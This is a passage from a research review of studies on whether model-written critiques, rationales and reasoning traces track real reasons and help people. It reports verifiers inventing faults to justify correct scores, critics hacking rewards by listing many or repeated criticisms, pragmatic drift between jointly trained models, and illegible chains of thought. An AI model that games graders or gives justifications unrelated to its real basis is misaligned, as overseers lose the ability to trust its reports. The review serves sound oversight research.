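| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
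|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | not reported | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Across two training sets and five kinds of test maze, the models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct traces in nine of the ten comparisons. None of the swapped-trace models' correct answers came with a valid trace. A person reading one of these traces would see a tidy record of a search, with coordinates and costs, that did not describe the maze being solved.

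Further training with an outcome reward made some models' answers more accurate but their traces less valid. For models trained on correct traces from random-wall mazes, accuracy on mazes of the same kind rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline is not inevitable, since validity stayed at about 98% on familiar mazes for models trained on mazes without loops.

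Extra calculation may explain why swapped traces helped, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the swapped traces still had the right format and some general information about mazes. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces was wrong and recovered as that share grew, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. Trace length also did not reliably match the amount of work a maze required. The rank correlation between length and difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. Each model also read its own trace, whereas a critique normally comes from another model.

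Critiques also add computation by prompting a second attempt. Cupiał and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts by letting models try each problem up to ten times. Between attempts, models received no feedback, their own feedback, or feedback from whichever available model helped them most. On olympiad mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 20.7 points without feedback, 24.7 with the models' own feedback and 36.9 with the best outside feedback. Across four kinds of task, repeated attempts alone produced 43% to 56% of the gain achieved with the best feedback.

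To detect this kind of help, researchers can replace the critique with a row of dots of the same length, or with a critique of a different piece of work. If the gain remains, the critique's content did not cause it. In the writing experiments of Kim and colleagues, the gain disappeared. The maze results come from models trained on irrelevant text, and an actor that has only received relevant critiques may do worse when given an irrelevant one.

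### Associations that people do not share

Models also respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Brinner and Zarrieß recount older experiments in which image classifiers assigned high-confidence labels to images that looked like random noise. In others, adding noise too faint for people to notice completely changed the classifier's prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute such results to optimisation, which quickly pushes an image outside the range the network has learned from, where the network behaves unpredictably.

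An automated search for good prompts can also produce text that helps a model but tells a person nothing. The search tries many strings and keeps those that raise the model's score, whether or not they are grammatical English, so the winning prompt may read as nonsense. It works because it happens to trigger associations that the model picked up in its earlier training, not because anyone agreed on a code.

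When two models train together, their language can also move away from ordinary usage. Researchers call one form of this change "pragmatic drift" and measure it by how much better a model understands another model than a person does. Hase and colleagues looked for it by doing the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. They predicted human answers from human explanations better than the simulator model did, but the simulator was better at predicting a model's answers from that model's explanations. The average difference was 12.83 percentage points. The explaining model had learned to imitate human explanations and had not trained against the simulator, so some of this gap exists before two models adapt to each other.

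Hase and colleagues then trained the two together, rewarding explanations that helped the simulator and penalising those that leaked. In one case the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21%. The overlap in phrasing with human explanations fell in all eight combinations of model, dataset and training method. An explanation with less overlap can still make sense to people, and the researchers did not test these explanations on people. But they warn that such training may increase pragmatic drift, as an earlier experiment with jointly trained models had found.

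A critic and a judge could drift while still using ordinary English, so that "a minor slip" gradually came to signal a fatal error. The penalty for straying from the starting model would do little to prevent this, because the phrase itself is familiar.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) measured usable information for machines and for people in the same product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and other models tried to predict its decision with and without the text of the listing. The older listings contained 0.645 bits of information about the decision, out of a possible 1 bit, and the newer ones contained 0.143 bits more. For people, who made their own choices from the same listings, the change was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from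 −0.044 to 0.014.

The listings made the model's decisions easier to predict, but not necessarily better. "Scarce" and "junk" were among the words that increased predictability most, while many positive words reduced it. The comparison with people is rough, because respondents had to estimate how well someone else could predict their choices. The data are also observational, so they do not show that sellers were writing for machines. But a change in style alone does not explain the rise, because the gain was only 0.019 bits when GPT-5-mini reworded old listings and kept the facts.

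Paraphrasing a critique is the most direct test of whether its help depends on its wording. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time unaided, 85% with the original critiques and 72% with paraphrased ones. Then 13 of the 15 points gained depended on the original wording. The paraphrase has to preserve every claim, because losing content could also lower accuracy. Researchers can use the same test on texts in which a model describes its own internal state.

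Giving the critiques to a different model can expose a code that only one judge has learned, but it is less useful for detecting associations that many models share. The rise in the Etsy listings appeared with labels from three families of models and with several models as the predictor, yet people showed no measurable gain. A critique that helps every available model may therefore give a person no useful information, and the only way to find out is to have people use it.

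## How often does a correct verdict come with a wrong critique?

As in the shirt example, a reward for the verdict is the same whether the critique describes a real fault or an invented one, so some experiments also grade the critique. In these, usually between a fifth and a half of correct verdicts come with a wrong or irrelevant critique, depending on the model and on what counts as wrong.

### Why a verdict is easier to guess than an answer

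Suppose a critic finds the real reason for a verdict in a share s of cases and guesses in the rest, with probability g of guessing right. The share of its correct verdicts that rest on a guess is then

(1 − s) × g / (s + (1 − s) × g)

If s is 0.6 and the critic otherwise picks between two responses at random, a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. If cues such as length or tone let it guess right 70% of the time, that share rises to 32%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would account for less than 0.1% of right answers.

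Wang and colleagues had models solve problems from MATH and choose between pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences for which people also wrote down their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, graded the solutions and the critiques. In mathematics, right answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. But among correct preferences, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7B version of RM-R1, a generative reward model trained on verdicts. These figures exclude wrong preferences, which almost always came with flawed critiques.

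In one example, two responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rated both as factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but for a different reason: the second contained historical errors.

Developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a comparison of two responses, which has only two possible outcomes.

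A finer scale does not solve the problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier, a model that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and as long as the verifier's output had the right format, its reward was

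1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

A verifier that always answered 0.5 would never earn a reward below 0.5. Shao and colleagues worried more that a verifier could detect a bad proof, for example from its vague style, then give it the right score, invent a fault to justify that score and still earn the full reward.

### Rejecting a bad proof for the wrong reason

The models in the HelpSteer3 comparison date from 2025, but newer ones make similar mistakes. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The experts analysed each proof to the end, because the first error is often trivial, and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and gave their reasons. Kong and colleagues scored each model once on the verdict alone and once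 on both the verdict and whether its reasons matched the experts' account of where and why the proof failed.

Grading the reasons lowered every model's scores on invalid proofs but hardly changed the scores on valid proofs, which contain no fatal error to find.

| Model | Score on invalid proofs, verdict only | Score with reasons graded | Share of credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3 | 55.1 | 25% |
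| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0 | 39.1 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 8% |
| Average of all 11 models | 57.5 | 45.2 | 21% |

The last column is only roughly the share of correct rejections whose reasons were wrong or incomplete, because the grader used four levels and a partly right critique may have kept some credit. Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least credit but also rejected the fewest invalid proofs, so it may have caught only the more obvious errors, which are easier to describe.

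The study's overall measure, Balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the scores on valid and invalid proofs. It fell by 9.0 points on average when reasons were graded as well as verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 76.0 to 74.1 on verdicts alone, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly ahead, by 65.1 to 64.9, when reasons were graded too.

The grader in this study was a model, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time. When the same model judged proofs, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. It graded reasons well because it could compare them with the experts' analysis, which is much easier than finding an error.

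Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when it judged directly whether a critique was right, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

The 92% comes from a sample of only 49, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. Even a grader that is right 92% of the time can distort the results. If 20% of critiques were flawed and the grader misjudged 8% of the flawed ones and 8% of the sound ones, it would mark about 25% as flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques as well as those of other models.

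### Wrong, or only different from what people said?

These studies treat human critiques as the correct answers. This is reasonable for proofs, where experts have checked every step. It is more doubtful for preferences between everyday responses, because a model's critique may identify a real flaw that people missed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, use a strict version of this comparison. GPT-5 split people's reasons for 1,000 preferences in HelpSteer3 into separate points, between three and seven for each preference. Each model under test gave a verdict and a list of five or so reasons, and another model matched these with the human points, scoring each match from 0 to 1. A reason could match only one point, so a single broad remark could not take credit for several. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is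 the average over all examples of

total matching score / number of human points

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a "count limit 100". People preferred the second of two responses and gave four points, including that the first response left out the name Tips and that its advertisements ran over 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 chose the same response and matched three of the four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose it but matched none of them, instead praising the response's emoji, labels and statement that it kept to the limit.

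Across the whole benchmark, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. The paper calls the pattern "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its aims, but the results show only that the model's stated reasons differ from people's.

Consistency measures how many of the human points a model recovers, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the model's reasons are false. A model gets no credit for a real flaw that nobody listed, and that flaw takes up a place in the model's list. Tasks can also be ambiguous. The user who asked for the advertisements never said whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words, and a model that assumed words would miss a human point without having made a mistake.

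In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by planting the errors. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each question and another with one known type of error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. Seven judges then chose between the two answers and explained their choices. An explanation counted as supporting the verdict if it identified the error or a relevant basis for comparison.

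On a set of hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide (11% to 78% for Gemini and 75% to 100% for Claude), so these figures can't support a ranking. The grading model also tended to be too strict. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 explanations and rejected the rest, all of which the annotator accepted. The results suggest that unsupported verdicts are more than a matter of human taste, but their rate remains uncertain.

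Agreement between model graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people. The Qwen team got almost identical results when two different models scored rationale consistency (R² = 0.983). But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that graders can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Three models rated how comprehensive pieces of legal reasoning were. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the average human rating (0.16 to 0.33). Because the people agreed so little, their average is also a noisy standard, and the result doesn't show that the models were wrong.

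### What training on verdicts does to critiques

The Qwen team also measured how critiques change during training. When one model learned from verdicts alone, its rationale consistency fell from 25.05% to 21.08% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.85% to 16.77% on creative writing, which different annotators had judged. During training, it earned almost the same reward for its verdicts as a second model that also learned from human reasons.

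The first model's reasons became less specific after training. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The model also made vague claims more often, such as saying that some code had a logical error without saying where. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of checking evidence, which adds little to the reward if surface cues lead to the right verdict about as often.

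Training on verdicts can have the opposite effect. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model to reason about a mathematical solution, label every step valid or invalid, and then judge the whole solution. Only the final judgement affected the reward. The model was still better at locating errors after training on only 3,200 solutions. Its score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none.

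The verdict in that experiment also had just two options, so the ease of guessing cannot be the whole explanation. Over many attempts, a model that checks the steps earns more than one that guesses, provided that checking makes its verdicts more accurate. Fan and colleagues express the condition as a lower bound on the information about the steps that the model's written reasoning must contain:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

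Here D is the correct verdict, Y is the set of correct labels for the steps, and R is what the model has worked out before it starts to write. The first term is the uncertainty about the verdict at that point. The second depends on how often the final verdict is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the model knew the correct label for every step. For example, suppose two verdicts are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model ends up right 90% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If knowing the step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

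In mathematics the last term is small, because a solution with no invalid steps usually has the right answer. It can be large for preferences, because someone who knew every flaw in two responses might still not know which one people preferred. That depends on how much each flaw mattered to them. Surface cues shrink the first term, because they can reveal the verdict before the model does any reasoning. A large last term or a small first term may reduce the bound to zero, and then the reasoning doesn't have to identify the real faults.

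Fan and colleagues' other results fit this account. The gains were smaller, between 2.5 and 5.4 points, on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns and may fail by leaving something out rather than by getting a step wrong. In a comparison on mathematics, a model that wrote out its reasoning before labelling the steps gained 13.9 points, while one that gave only labels gained 0.7.

The benefit can fade even in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved rapidly during training, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut for predicting that a solution was wrong without working out where.

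### Rewarding the critique as well

Shao and colleagues closed their loophole by adding a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's critique instead of the proof. Experts rated a sample of critiques, and the meta-verifier learned to give similar ratings. Its rules are:

- 0 if every fault that the critique names is unfounded;
- 0.5 if only some are unfounded, or if the critique contains misstatements or gives a score that doesn't fit the faults it found;
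- 1 otherwise.

The verifier's new reward is the product of three numbers: one for format, one for the accuracy of its score, and the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. Suppose experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing step, and the verifier also gives it 0.5. If its critique names the missing step, the reward is 1. If the critique also includes an invented fault, the reward is 0.5, and if it names only invented faults, the reward is 0. If the three numbers were added instead, the verifier would still get credit for the right score in the last case.

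With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The averages also do not show what share of critiques were wrong, since 0.85 could mean that 15% were completely unfounded or that 30% were partly wrong.

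The meta-verifier's instructions also require it to accept a critique that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. The rise to 0.96 is therefore evidence that the verifier invented fewer faults, but not that it missed fewer.

Invented faults matter because DeepSeek used the verifier to label new proofs for training. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof. When a critique reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked the critique several times, and a majority of those checks decided whether it was valid. A proof received the lowest score that any critique had given it if enough valid critiques supported that score. If no critique reported a valid fault, the proof received a score of 1. DeepSeek discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

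DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model to criticise its own work under a similar reward, and the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends meta-verification to models that check images. Its best results came from verifiers that marked a fault with a box on the image instead of describing it in words, and that were trained with the two rewards kept separate.

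For preferences, the extra reward usually depends on human critiques. In Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, a wrong preference earns no reward, and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main points are similar enough to a person's. They first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human points that the critique covered. The model learned to list far too many criticisms, and its performance on benchmarks got worse. They then switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the critique's own points that match. After long training, the model began to repeat the same criticism, so the grader now gives repetitive critiques a similarity of zero.

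Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the training data came with human critiques. For the rest, a second model called MetaRM predicts the reward. MetaRM keeps learning during training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the critiques changed. *EnGRICH* turns human critiques into general criteria that can apply to pairs without a human critique. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a reward for the critic's judgements on individual criteria.

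The Qwen team multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, which is higher when reasons that match human points come earlier in the model's list. Suppose there are four human points and the model matches two of them. If the matches are its first and third reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. This training raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 to 37.18%. On creative writing it rose only from 23.85% to 25.26%, so most of the improvement did not carry over to a new kind of text. Training on the reasons alone failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

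### Do better critiques come with better verdicts?

Four of these studies compare a model trained on verdicts alone with one that also earned a reward for its critiques.

| Study | What the extra reward requires | Change in verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The faults it names exist | None |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B model | Its main points resemble a person's | 61.6% to 63.4% on average over seven benchmarks |
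| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B model | Its reasons match people's reasons | 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench |
| Kong and colleagues | Its analysis agrees with the experts' | Balanced F1 from 66.4 to 69.0 |

Two of the gains need qualification. The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Kong and colleagues tested on only 94 proofs, so the improvement on invalid proofs, from 67.3% to 72.1%, amounts to fewer than five proofs.

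Accuracy may have stayed level in DeepSeek's case because a verifier can score well with the meta-verifier by leaving out false claims, which does not help it find anything new. The other three rewards favour critiques that name what people found, so the model has to look for more faults, and finding them can change its verdict.

The choice of test may matter too, because a shortcut that works on one collection may fail on another. Shao and colleagues measured accuracy on proofs from the same collection as the training data. The Qwen team's two models also earned nearly equal rewards for their verdicts during training, and the gap appeared on other benchmarks. The choice of test can't explain everything, because RM-NLHF also raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself, from 71.3% to 73.8%.

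The reasons people give also contain information that a preference alone lacks. The comparisons used the same examples with and without the extra reward, so they do not show whether putting the same effort into collecting more preferences would have helped as much.

Wang and colleagues tested the content of the critiques more directly. They again used a model to act on the critiques, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of responses with critiques of them and telling it to make only the changes the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, 87.2% of the resulting programs were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with those of the critic trained on verdicts alone. On mathematics problems the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. RM-NLHF had chosen the pairs of responses in both cases, so the difference comes from the critiques.

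## Do the texts that help models most make sense to people?

Few studies measure both how much a text helps a model and what people think of it. The closest studies examine rationales or reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, and none of them tested critiques. A critique is usually much shorter than a reasoning trace and comments on someone else's work, so findings about long, wandering text may not apply to critiques.

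### Reading what a model learns from

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They trained four small models on CoTemp QA, a set of questions about what else was true of a person at a given time. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks who else employed him while he worked at a university from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the museum where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

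Every training example had a question, a trace and the right answer. Bhambri and colleagues varied the kind of trace:

- R1 traces, which DeepSeek's R1 wrote on questions that it answered correctly;
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini;
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's trace and answer;
- rule-based traces, in which a program named the type of question and copied out the relevant fact.

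R1 traces produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models, the exception being Qwen3-8B. Rule-based traces produced the lowest.

People then rated the traces on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier paper on the same ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reports 100 participants in some places and 125 in another. The 2026 version by Bhambri and colleagues reports 100, in four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions.

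| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-based traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me see why the model gave its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| It fitted the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
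| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper labels these figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so they are probably averages.

R1 traces came last in every row, and people rated them significantly less clear than all three alternatives. But a rating of 3.4 is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so on balance people agreed that they could follow the traces, though they found them exhausting. One question asks which post a politician held while he sat in the European Parliament. R1's trace is in fluent English, but it runs to more than 300 words, goes back and forth over whether party membership counts as a post, and dismisses two entries in the list as likely errors. The rule-based trace has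 40 words.

The summaries support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini could turn R1 traces into short texts that people rated at about 4.5, which would be hard to do if the traces were gibberish or relied on a private code. Yet three of the models were less accurate when trained on the summaries than when trained on the full traces, so the summaries left out something useful to those models. It may have been the repeated checks and dead ends, or just the extra length, but the experiment can't show which.

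Nobody in the study had to answer a question or find a mistake, because each example showed the model's answer next to the trace. This matters for ratings such as "no major gaps", where the rule-based traces scored highest even though they don't explain why the other entries in the list were ruled out. R1's traces often go through those entries one by one, so a person who wanted to check the answer might learn more from them despite liking them less.

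The models and the people also used the traces differently. Each model studied traces for up to 3,798 questions and then had to write its own for new questions, whereas each person read five. A critique has a different purpose from the traces the models studied, because its reader uses it to decide about the work at hand rather than to learn to write similar text.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the traces had to be right. They gave some models rule-based traces with the wrong question type and the wrong fact but the right answer. The table shows the percentage of CoTemp QA questions that each model answered correctly.

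| Training examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.3 | 44.7 | 82.9 |
| Correct traces and answers | 52.9 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Incorrect traces and answers | 63.9 | 45.6 | 79.3 |

All three models thus did worse with the traces that people found clearest than with no traces, and the two smaller models did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly found in maze experiments that traces from the wrong maze often helped more than traces from the right one. These results depend on the task, however. On MARCO, a set of real search queries with long passages, Qwen3-1.7B answered 26.3% correctly after training on correct traces, 20.3% after incorrect traces and 3.4% after answers alone.

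### Do rationales improve people's answers?

Ratings don't show whether people do any better with a text than without it. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured this directly, using models that are now old. Five people answered each question, read a model's rationale and answered again. Joshi and colleagues took the majority answer each time and sorted the rationales into three groups:

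- useful, if people were wrong before reading and right afterwards;
- not useful, if they were wrong afterwards;
- unsure, if they were right both times.

The table gives the results for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
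| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |

Of the three models, the most accurate wrote the smallest share of useful rationales and the largest share that left people with a wrong answer. The paper describes the "not useful" group as misleading, which is too strong because the group includes cases where people were wrong before they read anything. Three models are too few to show a trend, and GPT-3 may write better because it is more than 200 times as large as T5-Large.

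Comparing individual questions avoids this problem. Joshi and colleagues measured how well a model's correctness on a question predicts whether its rationale will be useful. They used Theil's U, which measures the fraction by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Theil's U was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Similarity to a human-written rationale predicted usefulness little better.

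Guessing may partly explain the weak link, as it does for verdicts, since about half of T5-Large's right answers to the yes/no questions could be luck. But lucky guesses are less likely when there are several options, and the link was just as weak on OBQA, which is multiple-choice. The definition of "useful" also contributes, because a rationale doesn't count as useful if people already knew the answer, even when the model gets it right.

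The remaining reason is that an answer and its rationale can differ in quality. Asked whether Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, a model correctly described Apollo as the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as the god of light and peace. Most people still answered no, though the expected answer was yes. Another rationale was false but useful. It dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance, an artistic movement of the early twentieth century, to the late 1600s. It also gave Al Capone's birth year as 1888, so people correctly concluded that he could have read the movement's works. A false text can therefore raise people's accuracy, just as it can for a machine reader.

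### A score that tests what the reader has learned

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a better way to predict whether a rationale helps people. They asked people new questions related to the original one, before and after showing them the original rationale. For example, one original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and its rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A related question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Others reword the original or need similar reasoning about a different subject. People did better on the new questions after reading useful rationales, but often did worse than before after reading ones that were not useful.

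The GEN-U score replaces the people in this test with two small language models. One answers the related questions without the rationale and the other answers them with it. Each related question receives a score:

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it;
- 0 if it is right both times;
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale.

GEN-U is the most common of these scores, so scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1 give a GEN-U of 1. The design offers some protection against answer leakage, because a rationale that contained only the word "yes" would help with the question about fitting inside Disneyland but suggest the wrong answer to the question of whether the Kremlin is bigger.

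GEN-U predicted human benefit better than the model's accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.227 against 0.035, but still only weakly. When Joshi and colleagues used GEN-U as a reward to train T5-Large, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0% and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's accuracy also fell, from 67.0% to 65.1%. The test set had about 460 questions, so the gain is roughly nine more useful rationales, which could easily be chance.

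### When the reasoning is gibberish

R1's traces on CoTemp QA were long but readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported unreadable reasoning on harder questions. Of 14 models, R1, its sibling R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to normal prose for the final answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models stayed more readable. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less readable reasoning, and readability fell as questions got harder.

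GPT-4o graded the readability of the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer choices, and its reasoning scored 4.30 on average.

Jose also tested whether the unreadable parts of the reasoning helped the model, by cutting the reasoning off where its legibility dropped below a threshold and having the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%. The unreadable text may have helped, but the cut also shortened the reasoning and removed any readable text that came later. A fairer test would replace the unreadable part with the same amount of readable reasoning.

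The result for R1 itself has not held up. R1 is an open model, so many companies host copies of it, and a badly configured copy can produce nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code but used a copy hosted by a different company.

| | Original provider (Targon) | New provider (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
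| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Answers correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Answers incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new provider, no score was higher than 5. The original copy had produced passages such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". On the questions where its average illegibility was 7 or more, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the new provider's copy on the same questions. The gibberish looks more like the result of a fault than a language that R1 had found useful.

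Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. But he pointed out that unreadable reasoning could still be better for a model than no further reasoning, even if readable reasoning would be better than both. Nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run had not tested this. In a separate experiment, Jose had collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although legibility seemed to help on some questions and hurt on others. He thinks the results for Alibaba's models depend less on the provider, but he is not confident.

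There is also evidence of unreadable reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model. A commenter on the blog post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes it as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that such phrases are an efficient shorthand, since repeating a word adds nothing, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. Nostalgebraist also describes o3's reasoning on hard science questions as odd but readable at first, and soon incomprehensible. These are observations of single texts, and they don't show whether the strange phrases made o3 more accurate.

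Using models to grade legibility is another weak point. Jose reports feedback that GPT-4o gave some legible reasoning a worse score because it was hard to follow. This confuses illegibility with difficulty, two problems that the CoTemp QA study helps to separate. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes further limits of using models as graders, and the difficulty of reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models. Emmons and colleagues also use a model to grade legibility.

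### A weaker model in place of a person

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, replace the grader with a weaker model that has to use the text. They cut off a strong model's reasoning trace partway and ask the weaker model to finish the task. The more a model's partial traces help weaker models reach the right answer, the higher its transfer utility. For the $40 shirt, a trace that stops after "The discount is $10, so the price before tax is $30" leaves the weaker model with one easy step, while one that stops after "40 × 0.75 ×" leaves it to work out what comes next.

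They applied this to about 84,000 traces from 12 models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. The abstract reports that the best-performing and most efficient models ranked lowest for transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy (81%) but ranked eleventh of the 12. QwQ ranked high with an accuracy of only 51%.

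Other strong models don't fit this pattern. Kimi-K2 and R1 both do very well on standard benchmarks, and they came first and third for transfer utility. The rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Trace length predicted transfer utility better, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B writes condensed traces, while Kimi-K2 and R1 write some of the longest. A weaker model seems to benefit when a trace includes more of the steps, and a strong model can include them without losing accuracy.

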